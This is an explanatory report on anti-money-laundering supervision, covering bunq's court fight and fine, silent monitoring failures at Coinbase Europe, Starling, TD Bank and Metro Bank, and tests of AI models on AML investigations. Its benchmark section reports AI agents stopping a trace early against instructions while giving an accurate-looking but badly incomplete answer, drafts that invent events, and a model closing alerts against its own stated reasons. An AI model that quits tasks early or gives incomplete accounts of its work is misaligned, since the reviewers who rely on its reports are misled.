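Bunq, an Amsterdam bank that deals with its customers through an app, used data to infer what ordinary new customers wanted an account for instead of asking them. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, ordered bunq to change its methods. Bunq sued, and in October 2022 it won on most of the disputed points. In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for failing to follow up on warning signs, including many that its own software had raised. The conduct behind the fine ended in May 2022, before the ruling, so bunq can't have been relying on its victory.

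### The regular user

Dutch AML law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship before it begins. Most banks do this with a questionnaire. Bunq analysed its data on existing customers, partly with AI, and found that the vast majority used their accounts in much the same way. It used this pattern to create a "regular user profile". *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a commentary by the law firm Allen & Overy, gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000.

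Bunq assumed that a new retail customer would fit this profile, which it considered low risk. It then kept checking whether the customer still fit and asked questions if not, according to Holland FinTech's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* (2022). For example, bunq would not question a student who receives €900 a month and pays rent, but it should ask about a €40,000 deposit into the student's account. For existing business customers, bunq updated the stated purpose from information already in its files.

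This method has a lot in its favour, because a launderer can tick "salary and household expenses" on a form as easily as anyone else, and behaviour is harder to fake for long. But the bank has postponed its questions until something looks odd, so the method depends heavily on somebody asking them then.

DNB inspected bunq in November 2018 and issued a formal instruction in July 2019. It objected that bunq had obtained no specific information from retail customers, and so learned the purpose of an account only once it was monitoring payments. DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer what the account was for, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. It also criticized several other parts of bunq's controls.

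### What the tribunal decided

The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, went through DNB's complaints one by one. Its findings, as the two commentaries and DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a later decision on bunq's objection to the fine, report them, were these:

| DNB's complaint or demand | The tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| Bunq only assumed the purpose of retail accounts | Not proved: a reasoned assumption can be enough to assess the risk |
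| Bunq took the purpose of business accounts from its existing files | Not proved: the law does not require a bank to ask |
| Bunq's transaction monitoring was inadequate | Not proved: bunq could compare payments with the purpose it had established |
| Bunq broke wider rules on managing integrity risks | Not proved |
| Bunq did not properly establish who ultimately owned its customers | Upheld |
| Bunq did not sufficiently investigate the source of customers' funds | Upheld |
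| Bunq broke the rules on politically exposed persons, such as senior politicians | Upheld |
| Bunq must have its repairs validated externally and supply a management declaration | Unnecessary for ending the breaches |

The tribunal started from the wording of the Dutch Act, which lists what due diligence must enable a bank to do, such as establish the purpose of a relationship, and leaves the method to the bank. DNB therefore had to prove that bunq's method left bunq unable to assess the risk, and showing that bunq had departed from the usual questionnaire wasn't enough. DNB failed to prove this for the retail profile.

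This is the best legal argument for automated methods in AML work. If a law sets only a goal, a statistical method that reaches the goal is as lawful as a form or an interview, and a supervisor who prefers the form has to show where the statistical method falls short. The argument applies equally to any other method that reaches the goal, including keeping customer records on paper.

The same argument explains why bunq lost on the source of funds. A bank may choose its method but is still responsible for the result, and the tribunal held that DNB may fault a bank whose wrong assessments lead it to miss that result. If a customer's payslip can't account for the size of the payments, for instance, DNB may expect the bank to ask further questions. A profile of the average customer can't show where one person's €100,000 came from. Banks also can't choose their own method where the law prescribes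 a step. Taking on a politically exposed person, for example, requires specific approval, which data analysis can't replace.

In a letter to its users, bunq (2022) announced a broader victory than this, writing that the court had "ruled firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy". But the tribunal had judged one bank's methods on one supervisor's evidence, and a bank with a cruder profile, or a supervisor with better evidence, might get a different result. The responsible Dutch minister was more careful. In an answer to parliament, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the minister said that the ruling was about a specific case and that its consequences were mainly for DNB to assess.

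According to another letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, DNB wanted to give banks more room to use machine learning for rating customers' risk and monitoring transactions. Its dispute with bunq was about whether the bank had to ask a question, and who had to prove that not asking was a mistake.

The ruling affected two fines that DNB had imposed on bunq in 2020 over the same inspection. DNB lowered them in December 2022, and the District Court of Rotterdam cut them sharply again in August 2023, while confirming that bunq had broken the rules in several files.

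### Thirty-six files

By then DNB had investigated bunq again. It found in 2021 that some breaches were continuing, gave the bank a last chance to fix them, and asked for customer files in 2022. DNB found ongoing monitoring insufficient in 24 of the 36 files it reviewed.

DNB used machine learning to help pick the first 15 retail customers. Its model, an "isolation forest", identifies customers whose data is easy to separate from everyone else's. DNB's supervisors then made the final choice. Bunq complained that such a model could be biased and a black box, even though the bank had gone to court for its own data analysis. DNB replied that selection did not indicate anything about the quality of a file, and that people had decided which files to examine.

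Bunq's argument about the sample was stronger. DNB had sought out unusual high-risk customers, so the failure rate of two in three files does not show how bunq treated its customers in general. Bunq said that eight of ten newer files met the standard, which suggests that its controls had improved. DNB answered that the law requires adequate monitoring of every customer, including unusual ones.

DNB based the fine on four of the files, explaining that proving a breach requires a long and detailed assessment of each one. A law that sets goals is harder to enforce in practice because the supervisor can't point to a missing form and has to show, customer by customer, that the bank failed to achieve the required result. The decision to impose the fine runs to 74 pages and came three years after the period it covers.

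### The flower trader and the crypto trader

Bunq had rated all four customers high risk. One was a company that traded in flowers and plants, with an expected volume on file of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months the company was expecting €1.5 million a month, more than 37 times the top of that range. Bunq noticed and asked for an explanation. According to DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), bunq's analyst called the new volume a "very high amount but their connections with suppliers justify it" and proposed clearing the account, and a colleague agreed.

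An attentive reader could have found gaps in the explanation. The trader said it bought flowers in Kenya, Ecuador, Israel and Colombia, but DNB found no payments to suppliers there. Over eight months, the trader received nearly €4 million from a Moscow company that it had left off its list of main customers. The contract behind those payments gave different values in Russian and English, and the payments far exceeded the value in the binding Russian version.

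Bunq's software had flagged 66 of the Moscow company's payments. DNB found no visible assessment of 57 of them, worth over €3.5 million. Two of the others carried a note that the customer used the account for regular business expenses such as telephone bills and salaries, although both payments were incoming. Bunq sent no report on the flower trader to the financial intelligence unit during the period DNB examined.

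Another of the four was a cryptocurrency trader with 248 alerts, of which 194 had no visible assessment. An analyst closed one of the other 54, about a luxury watch, with the note "No risk there", citing good business income, but DNB found nothing in the file to support this. The only evidence of the man's means was one month's payslip, which didn't fit the sums he was moving.

An internal investigation at bunq concluded that "This user is likely to be involved in money laundering" and listed the reasons, including cash deposits, unrelated senders and money that left as soon as it arrived. Bunq decided to ask him for more information, but DNB found no further questions to him after that. Bunq blocked his account at times and reported 70 of his transactions, but DNB couldn't tell why it had reported those and not similar ones.

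In the third case, the software itself failed, raising no alerts about a young woman whose pattern of payments DNB considered striking for someone her age. The remaining customer's file again showed poorly explained closures and seemingly arbitrary reporting.

### Bunq's answer

Bunq argued that DNB had promised in a telephone call in September 2023 to take no more enforcement action over earlier events, and that bunq had given up an appeal in return. DNB denied making a promise. It pointed out that bunq hadn't mentioned one six months later, when DNB announced that it intended to start penalty proceedings.

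On the substance, bunq relied on the reading of the law that had helped it in 2022. It argued that the Act requires a result and that it had achieved one, because its system raised alerts on three of the four customers, its analysts looked into all four, and it eventually reported transactions by all of them. DNB replied that bunq was counting activities, whereas the law requires a bank to examine unusual payments critically enough to recognise them. DNB's argument is stronger, because bunq achieved little if it could write "likely to be involved in money laundering" and then carry on much as before.

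Bunq also stressed that no monitoring system catches everything and that catching more suspicious payments means raising more false alerts. DNB accepted this, but argued that an analyst who looks at a high-risk customer as a whole can find payments the software missed. Bunq's analysts had mostly looked at the payment that raised the alert.

According to bunq, assessments were missing because analysts reviewed similar alerts in batches, so a payment without a note could still have been part of a review. This can be sensible, since analysts can learn more from related payments together than one at a time. But bunq first gave this explanation in June 2025, with undated spreadsheets whose alert numbers didn't match those it had supplied earlier. In some batches, DNB found no recorded reason for any of the alerts. In mid-2022, many alerts from 2021 were still marked as waiting for a customer's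 reply.

DNB rejected the objection on 14 October 2025, and bunq appealed to the courts on 24 November, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025). The fine was therefore not final when DNB last updated that notice on 18 December 2025. A spokesperson told Silicon Canals, a technology news site, that bunq takes its role as gatekeeper very seriously and had strengthened its systems in response to these cases. Bunq finished its improvement programme at the end of 2024, and DNB counted this in the bank's favour when setting the fine.

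### Software, staffing or authority?

Most of the failure came after the software had raised alerts. It flagged the flower trader and the crypto trader repeatedly, sometimes because a payment had crossed a machine-learning model's threshold. DNB deliberately didn't assess how bunq had combined fixed rules with machine learning, because the tribunal had confirmed that banks may choose their own methods. The fine is therefore not a judgment of the quality of bunq's AI, although the monitoring did have gaps, since one customer triggered no alerts.

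The way alerts were presented to analysts may also have been part of the problem. If the 200th alert on a customer looks like just another payment, an analyst will probably treat it like the 199th. Bunq could have programmed the system to send the whole file to a senior colleague after, say, 20 alerts, and to stop analysts from closing any more until that person had decided whether to keep the customer. Bunq had the alert totals in its own system, unlike MoneyGram's analysts, who lacked the complaint totals for each outlet.

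Bunq's own defence suggests that it had too few analysts. It objected that DNB had studied four files in great detail, while bunq's analysts had to get through thousands. The analysts chose their reasons for closing an alert from a standard list, which would explain why they recorded "business expenses" for incoming money. But DNB's published decisions don't give the number of alerts an analyst handled in a day, and DNB redacted the number of customers. Poor training or a habit of believing customers could also have produced the same files.

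Authority is even harder to judge. Bunq blocked accounts, so it had the power to halt payments. DNB found no traceable decision on whether the bank was still willing to take the risk from the crypto trader. The flower trader was bunq's largest customer outside the financial sector, which gave the bank a commercial reason to be easily satisfied, but there is no evidence that a sales department fought to keep it, as there was at MoneyGram. DNB blacked out who had agreed to clear that account, so outsiders can't tell whether the compliance officer saw the file.

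DNB also did not establish that any of the four customers had laundered money, since bunq's breach was its failure to find out. The questionnaire DNB had wanted in 2019 probably wouldn't have helped. The crypto trader had told bunq when he joined that he wouldn't spend €7,500 or more a month, and the flower trader's file contained an expected volume. Bunq had both figures to compare with the payments, but still didn't investigate either customer properly.

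## Automated monitoring that failed unnoticed: Coinbase Europe and Starling Bank

Bunq's analysts failed to follow up alerts, but at Coinbase Europe and Starling the software failed to raise alerts in the first place. The problem lasted a year at Coinbase Europe, the Irish company through which the American crypto exchange Coinbase serves customers in Europe and elsewhere, and more than five years at Starling, a British app-based bank. The faults were in ordinary rules and name matching, which are much easier to test than an AI model.

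### Five of Coinbase's 21 rules

Coinbase Europe outsourced its transaction monitoring to a sister company in the United States, Coinbase Inc., whose system checked payments against 21 rules. Five of the rules looked for direct or indirect dealings with blockchain addresses (roughly, crypto account numbers) linked to high-risk activity such as ransomware. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), three configuration errors dating from October 2020 stopped these five rules from matching certain payments.

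The errors affected 30,442,437 payments, worth about €176 billion, between 23 April 2021, when Irish AML law began to apply to Coinbase Europe, and 29 April 2022. These were about 31% of its payments in that period. The other 16 rules kept working, so analysts still received more alerts than they could handle. In 2023 Coinbase Europe filed more suspicious activity reports than any other firm in Ireland, so a high number of reports is weak evidence that monitoring is complete.

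Coinbase Inc. found the first error in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, during a review by an outside firm. It corrected each within about three weeks, but only for future payments. Working through the old ones took almost three years:

- **August 2022:** Coinbase Inc. finished running the missed payments through the five rules and identified 184,790 for review. This took longer than planned because the group had put other regulatory problems first.
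- **May 2023:** The review of those payments began.
- **March 2024:** Reviewers had covered about 93% of them.
- **March 2025:** They finished the rest.

The exercise led to 2,708 suspicious activity reports on payments worth over €13 million, with some reports filed more than three years after the payment. The suspicions included scams, drugs and child sexual abuse material. The Central Bank could not say whether any of the payments resulted in a crime, but Coinbase Europe removed some customers later than it should have.

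Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for the monitoring but had no effective way to oversee it. Its sister company first mentioned the re-check in November 2022, in one line of a presentation. In February 2023 the sister company sent a document describing the fault, attached to a request for approval of something else. Nobody at Coinbase Europe asked further questions until May. Senior managers then knew of the problem, but the board heard about it only in October and the Central Bank only in November.

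The Central Bank had meanwhile registered the company, relying partly on assurances about an ordinary backlog of alerts. Managers also reported on that backlog to the board, and in October 2023 they said the work on it was complete. But the backlog contained only alerts the system had raised, so clearing it did not address the payments the system had missed.

Coinbase Europe could not have stopped any business over a fault it did not know about. By the time it received the document, the rules had been working properly for nine months. It then needed the power to demand more reviewers from its sister company.

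The Central Bank judged the conduct negligent. It started with 7% of the company's average annual turnover of about €417 million, increased that amount by 5% for the late disclosure, then reduced the result by 30% for settling, which left a fine of €21,464,734. The High Court has confirmed the sanctions, according to the title of the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* as copied on the legal database vLex.

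### 39 names out of 3,088

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, a fault in the bank's screening system meant that from July 2017 it compared individual customers with only 39 of the 3,088 entries on the British sanctions list. Those 39 entries were for people with British citizenship or residency.

Starling's compliance department discovered this on 30 January 2023, when a review found that the system had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. The bank corrected the setting within 11 days and rescreened its 3.5 million customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At least one person on the list had opened an account.

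The FCA had noticed the effect almost two years earlier. In a letter in March 2021, it told Starling that the bank was in practice screening customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the United Kingdom, contrary to its own policy. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the country without the authorities knowing. Apparently nobody responded by checking which names the system was using.

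Starling had no record of ever testing the screening and kept no figures on the number of alerts. Even a rough count would have helped. The repaired system produced about 14 alerts for every 1,000 customers. At that rate, a bank that takes on 10,000 customers a week should expect roughly 140 alerts a week from those new customers alone, and a week with none would strongly suggest that something was broken.

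In September 2021, at the FCA's request, Starling agreed not to open new accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its AML controls, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts, for 49,183 customers. In one episode, a control failed to update, and 294 people whom Starling had removed over financial crime concerns were able to open new accounts.

Consultants later found that senior managers had different ideas about who was responsible for the restriction. The FCA had ordered Starling to stop this business, but nobody had told the engineers who had to build the restriction into the bank's systems. Automated daily checks greatly reduced the breaches in 2023, and in April 2024 Starling reported its first month without any.

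The FCA fined the bank £28,959,426. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised.

### Why better alert reviews would not have helped

Analysts who review alerts never see the payments that raised none, so better analysts or a second review of closed alerts would not have exposed these faults. The firm's records do include the missed payments, so someone could check a random sample of payments that raised no alert, but this is a slow way to find a fault. Coinbase Europe handled about 98 million payments in the affected period, and 184,790 of them, about one in 530, needed review. A reviewer would have had to check about 1,600 random payments against the lists of risky addresses to have a 95% chance of finding one of these. Testing each of the 21 rules directly would have been much quicker.

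Overseeing a system is therefore a different job from overseeing cases. Whoever oversees the system has to check which payments the software examines and whether its rules work. A good investigator may not have the training or access to do this.

### People who knew: TD Bank

People at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, asked the right questions, but for years this made little difference. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of transactions, worth about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the network that American banks use for wages and bills, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank admitted.

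Employees proposed monitoring those transfers in 2012, and an executive refused. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success. Senior managers expected departments to keep their budgets level from year to year, a policy the bank called a "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its American AML programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits there rose by about 26%. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, one of them with help from five employees.

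The bank's compliance officer was a human with relevant credentials who could be personally penalised under American law. Throughout 2020 the officer received regular reports in which a money launderer's companies stood out for buying millions of dollars in bank cheques, mostly with cash. The officer did not read the reports carefully, assuming that other executives were receiving them too, but the officer was the only recipient.

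FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the officer had no direct authority over the executive who ran the monitoring technology. FinCEN concluded that merely appointing an officer does not satisfy the law. (TD neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its guilty plea.)

Having a human in the role is therefore not a safeguard in itself. TD's case is also a poor argument for replacing the officer with software, because the software would have had the same budget and lacked the same data. The people who noticed problems were mostly junior. They included the employees who proposed new rules and a branch manager who warned regional managers that tellers were uncomfortable handling the launderer's cash. None of them had authority, and the officer, who had some, used it poorly.

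Not everyone at TD understood the whole gap, either. After 2017, internal assessments wrongly stated that the monitoring covered domestic transfers, and the bank never ran a test that would have revealed the error. In 2023, a consultant compared the monitoring with a new system and found large differences. Executives saw at least four presentations on the subject but did not tell regulators or put temporary controls in place.

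Authorities outside TD eventually restricted its business. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* FinCEN imposed a further $1.3 billion penalty and, for the first time, required a review of which employees took part in the misconduct or failed to escalate it. The OCC (2024), the federal regulator of national banks, restricted the bank's growth by capping the total assets of TD's American banks, at $434 billion according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

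### Test payments

The most direct way to find a silent failure is to test the system on cases with known answers. Starling could have created a fictitious customer with the name and details of a sanctioned person living abroad and checked whether the system raised an alert. Coinbase Inc. could have run a test payment involving a listed address through each of the five rules.

Test cases have to cover the different kinds of business a firm actually does. The Coinbase group called its re-check the "ERC-20 Lookback", after a common standard for tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. The name suggests that the errors affected those tokens. If so, a test payment in bitcoin might not have revealed them.

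Writing the test can expose a bad rule. TD added Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, to two existing rules. The rules flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days, but Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days. Anyone who tried to come up with a realistic Zelle payment that triggered the rules would have seen the problem. TD nevertheless told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

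### Counting what goes in

Test payments do not show whether all real payments reach the system. To check that, a firm has to reconcile volumes by comparing the number of payments in its ledger with the number the software has examined.

Metro Bank, another British bank, did not do this when it launched automated monitoring in June 2016. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, a timing error kept the account's record out of the monitoring system, which then rejected the payments because it did not recognise the account. This error and other data faults left over 60 million payments, worth more than £51 billion, unmonitored by December 2020, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Metro. Staff raised concerns about rejected data in 2017 and 2018. A committee agreed to look into it, but the final minutes left out the decision. Metro found the timing error only in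 April 2019, while testing an upgrade to a different system.

Metro now compares the records it sends each day with those the monitoring system accepts or rejects. Metro's totals could have matched while millions of payments sat in the rejected folder, so a bank has to count rejected payments as unmonitored. It also has to start the count from its ledger, because a count of records sent misses any that were never sent. *Metro Bank*, a comment by the law firm Hickman & Rose, notes that problems with the data entering these systems seem to recur across British banks.

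Firms should also count alerts, separately for each rule. At Coinbase Europe, alerts from the 16 working rules could easily have hidden a drop in alerts from the other five.

### Changes and pauses

In 2011 TD switched off several rules on large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. Change control, the practice of recording and approving every change to a system, could have prevented this by putting an expiry date on the pause. If the pause had ended after 30 days unless the compliance officer renewed it, keeping the rules off for that long would have required someone to justify more than 100 renewals.

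An update to an AI model is also a change, even when the vendor makes it and the bank's settings stay the same. The bank should rerun its test cases after each update and compare the results with the previous ones.

Software can do much of this work, including the daily counts and test payments, and will probably do it more reliably than people. But the checks can also contain errors, so somebody other than their builder has to test them. When Metro went back over its unmonitored payments, a coding error left out more than 4,000 alerts, and the bank discovered the error only because it audited the exercise.

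### Authority to suspend

When a test fails, somebody needs the power to stop the affected business until the control works again. This seldom means closing the whole bank. Starling could have stopped opening personal accounts for the 11 days it took to repair its screening, though the FCA doesn't mention such a pause. TD launched Zelle in 2017 but put no Zelle payments through its monitoring system until 2020. It could have delayed the launch until it had suitable rules.

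The EU regulation guarantees a compliance officer only the power to propose measures, so a firm that wants its officer to be able to suspend a product must grant that power itself. It would be wise to set the conditions for a suspension in advance, because managers will find reasons to wait once a pause is costing money. For example, software might block new accounts whenever more than 0.5% of a day's payments fail to reach the monitoring system. It can apply that rule at any hour, but only the officer should be able to lift the suspension.

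## AI models tested on money-laundering investigations

A bank that wants to test an AI agent needs cases with known answers. These are easy to write for sanctions-list checks but hard to write for investigations, which end in a judgement. In December 2026, Bretton AI, which sells AI agents to banks, published a set of investigation cases called L1 AML Bench, where "L1", or level 1, is the industry's name for first-line investigation. The best of the 14 AI models tested passed 43% of the cases (Randall, 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?*).

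### L1 AML Bench

The benchmark has 79 cases. To pass one, a model has to both decide correctly whether to escalate the alert and write an accurate record that a bank could defend. In the furniture importer's case, a model that escalated the alert but got the number of senders wrong would presumably fail.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). Because the test had only 79 cases, each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and a different set of cases could easily change the order.

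Across all 14 models, the decision matched the human analysts' decision in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. In 37% of attempts, the model made the right decision but wrote an inadequate record. A model could therefore escalate a launderer correctly and still fail the case, so Randall misreads the score in concluding that AI "catches less than half" at best. Still, 65% is not impressive for a choice between closing and escalating, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The poor records matter too, as bunq's fine showed.

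Most of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement, which accounted for at least 70% of them in 11 of the 14 models. Data errors accounted for the rest, so better access to a bank's records would fix only a minority of these mistakes. The models also did much worse on complicated cases, with the average pass rate falling to 13% when a customer had dealt with ten or more counterparties. The importer, with six senders and one payee, would be one of the simpler cases.

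All 14 models failed the same 24 cases. If each attempt had an independent 28% chance of passing, all 14 would fail a given case only about 1% of the time, or less than one case in 79. The models therefore tend to fail on the same cases, so a bank that used one model to check another would probably catch fewer errors than it would if their failures were independent.

### Who decides the right answer?

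The models may have failed those 24 cases because the cases are hard, because the standard for the record is very strict, or because the answers are debatable. A benchmark that treats human analysts' decisions as correct includes their mistakes. The FFIEC accepts that deciding whether to report a suspicion is subjective, and two competent analysts will sometimes disagree about whether to escalate. If they disagree on one case in ten, even a perfect investigator can't expect to match one analyst's answers every time.

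Bretton could settle much of this by giving the 79 cases to a second group of analysts and grading their work by the same standard. Randall reports no score for such a group. If experienced analysts passed 90% of the cases, the models would be far behind. If they passed 50%, the best model would be close to human level, and most banks wouldn't meet the standard either.

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated innocent customers. Missing an escalation is the more dangerous mistake, because a senior analyst can correct a needless one, but nobody may look at a closed alert again. The finding depends on the mix of cases, however. If 60 of the 79 cases called for escalation, a model that was wrong on 35% of both kinds would miss 21 escalations and make about 7 needless ones, even though its error rate was the same for each. A bank can also tell a model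 to escalate when in doubt, though this gives senior staff more work.

The scores probably understate what the newest models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which appear among the latest models in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, are not in the top five. Bretton probably did not test them, since it seems unlikely that they scored below 33%.

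Bretton also has a commercial interest in the result. It builds its agents by adding controls to general-purpose models, so a test on which such models do badly helps to sell those controls. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and another company's test gave a similar result. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports that Cove Labs, which specialises in evaluating AI models, tried models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and the best ones got one risk rating in three wrong. Randall's article doesn't give the score of Bretton's own agents on the same 79 cases, which would be the most useful number for a bank choosing a supplier.

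### A simpler task with clearer answers

Clearing a sanctions alert needs less judgement. An analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the entry on the list and closes the alert if they clearly belong to different people. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested three AI models that a bank can run on its own computers. The test used the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were created by slightly altering the names or birth dates of listed people.

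The models sent 31%, 71% and 98% fewer innocent customers to a senior investigator than a fixed rule that checked only dates of birth, because they could also recognise that two similar names belonged to different people. But they wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert.

Huyut had set the safety test in advance. A model would pass if, after allowing for chance, the share of listed people it missed was at most 2 percentage points higher than the rule's. All three models passed. Huyut then found that a programming error had given 21 of the listed customers dates of birth that really conflicted with the list. The rule had cleared such customers, as the bank's policy required, but the test had counted them as misses. Without these 21, who made up under 2% of the listed customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. Huyut found the error only by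 tracing every one of the rule's apparent misses. An error in the answers to 79 laundering cases could be harder to spot, since no simple rule gives the right result.

The models also failed in different ways. One treated small date errors as conflicts, another mistook reordered or mistyped names for those of different people, and the third closed alerts even though its own written reasons supported escalating them. Huyut recommends running a fixed date check before the model and escalating every doubtful name.

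Even so, the name-matching software missed more listed people than the models did. It raised an alert for only 69% of those with an Arabic name in Turkish spelling. As at Starling, the worst gap was in the screening, and a better investigator would not have helped because the missed people never reached that stage.

### Following stolen crypto

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 crypto security incidents from 2018 to 2025 to test how well AI agents trace money already known to be stolen. The agent receives a few known transfers, 14 on average. It can then look up accounts and transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, follow the money through swaps and splits, and decide when to stop. At the end, it submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the case, and the researchers compare this list with hidden labels from two earlier studies.

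They ran GPT-6 Astra once on each case, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries. On average, 81% of the transfers it reported were correct, and it reported 60% of the transfers it should have found. The averages hide very large differences:

| Case | Laundering transfers | Reported by the agent | Correct | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 129 | 112 | 112 | 87% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 712 | 65% |
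| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 49 | 94% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 1,964 | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 1,533 | 0.4% |

The 60% average gives the LCX theft the same weight as the Upbit theft, which involved over 3,000 times as many transfers. Overall, the agent found about 12,000 of the 691,539 transfers, or 1.7%.

In their summary, Fu and colleagues report a more flattering figure, 84.73% "query coverage". This is the share of relevant transfers that appeared in the search results, whether or not the agent reported them. In the BadgerDAO case, all 189 relevant transfers appeared, but the agent's answer included only one of them, which it had been given at the start.

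The Upbit result would worry a compliance officer most. The agent stopped after 34 of its 50 rounds, although its instructions were to continue while it had leads to follow. Its list was 85% correct, so a reviewer who checked a few entries would have found most of them correct and seen no sign of the 430,000 transfers missing from the list.

Some of the omissions were harmless. In one case the agent left out 193 relevant transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money. The benchmark also has no human score for comparison, and an investigator working by hand would also struggle to list 430,000 transfers. It doesn't test whether the agent can recognize suspicious activity, because each case starts from a known crime. A first-line analyst usually has to work out whether a crime took place.

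### Drafting the report

Once a bank decides to report a customer, someone has to write the report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages take American investigators between 25 and 315 minutes. Naik and colleagues first gave case data directly to the models of the time, such as GPT-4. The drafts were good in simple cases, but in complicated ones the models invented events and dealings with customers, even when told not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time saved.

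The Co-Investigator AI system divides the work among several programs. One masks personal data before it goes to an outside model, and another estimates which crimes the case might involve. A planning program then starts specialized programs that analyze, for example, payment speed, locations or messages. One program writes the draft, and another checks its amounts, dates and names against the original data. A human investigator edits the result.

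Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts. Naik and colleagues report that the drafts were 70% complete on average and saved about 61% of the investigators' time. Both percentages were converted from ratings. The investigators gave efficiency an average of 3.06 out of 5, which the researchers converted to 61%. Because the scale starts at 1, a system that got the lowest rating from everyone would still be reported as saving 20% of their time. The 100% for detecting unusual locations, which the paper describes as perfect accuracy, is also an average rating of 5 out of 5.

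The ratings show only that six experienced people found the drafts moderately useful. To measure the time saved, the researchers could have timed investigators on similar cases with and without a draft, then had someone else check both sets of reports for errors.

### What vendors claim

Vendors' figures are much higher than any in these tests. Bretton AI reports that its customer Meso, a crypto payment firm, cut the time it spends on alerts by 90%, reduced the false alerts its staff handle by 95% and can now handle ten times as many alerts. The first and last figures are the same claim, since staff who need a tenth of the time can do ten times the work. Castellum.AI, a competitor, advertises that its agent resolves up to 95% of alerts and cuts review time by 83% (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). Risk managers at the crypto exchange Coinbase expected a language model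 to shorten basic checks by as much as 99%, but they made that forecast before the tool was in use (*AI could cut time for money laundering checks by 99%*, Risk.net).

Even if these claims are true, a bank can learn little from them, because an agent can resolve 95% of alerts quickly by closing nearly all of them. None of the claims includes the most important number, the share of suspicious customers whose alerts the agent closed.

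Ripjar (2026), which sells screening software, commissioned a survey of 400 senior managers in four countries. It found that 28% of firms had fully deployed AI in screening and that wide adoption had not yet produced a measurable impact. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts, and writes a short explanation of each alert. The system raised 302 alerts a month, compared with 211 under the older rules, and a larger share of them proved right. Analysts said the explanations helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before they began a full investigation.

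The time an agent saves depends heavily on how often its work is good enough to keep. Suppose an investigation takes an analyst 30 minutes, checking an agent's version takes 10, and the analyst has to redo every case the agent fails. At a pass rate of 43%, the average case takes 10 + 0.57 × 30, or about 27 minutes, so the agent saves only 3 minutes. At 90%, the average case would take 13 minutes. If a firm reports a 90% saving, either its agent does far better on everyday alerts than the models did on Bretton's cases, or its staff spend very little time checking.

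### What the outside validation examined

The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* reports on the most relevant outside check. Kaufman Rossin, an American accounting and advisory firm, reviewed the accuracy and stability of Bretton's agents for customer checks, AML and sanctions. It also examined whether someone can trace how an agent reached a decision, how Bretton manages changes and monitors the agents, and how all this compares with industry practice and regulators' guidance.

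That list is sensible and covers several of the weaknesses that went unnoticed at Coinbase Europe and Metro Bank. The Paypers reports that Kaufman Rossin examined the agents' accuracy but gives no figures. A bank would also need to test the agents on its own customers, because an agent that works well on salary accounts at an American online bank may do badly with flower importers in Amsterdam.

Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin praised combining language models with fixed rules and "mandatory human review before final decisions". This is hard to reconcile with Meso's figures, because if a person reviews every decision, staff can't be handling 95% fewer false alerts. Perhaps Meso uses the agents differently, or Bretton does not count closing an alert as a final decision. A bank should ask which explanation is right, because under the second, no person would see most of the cases.

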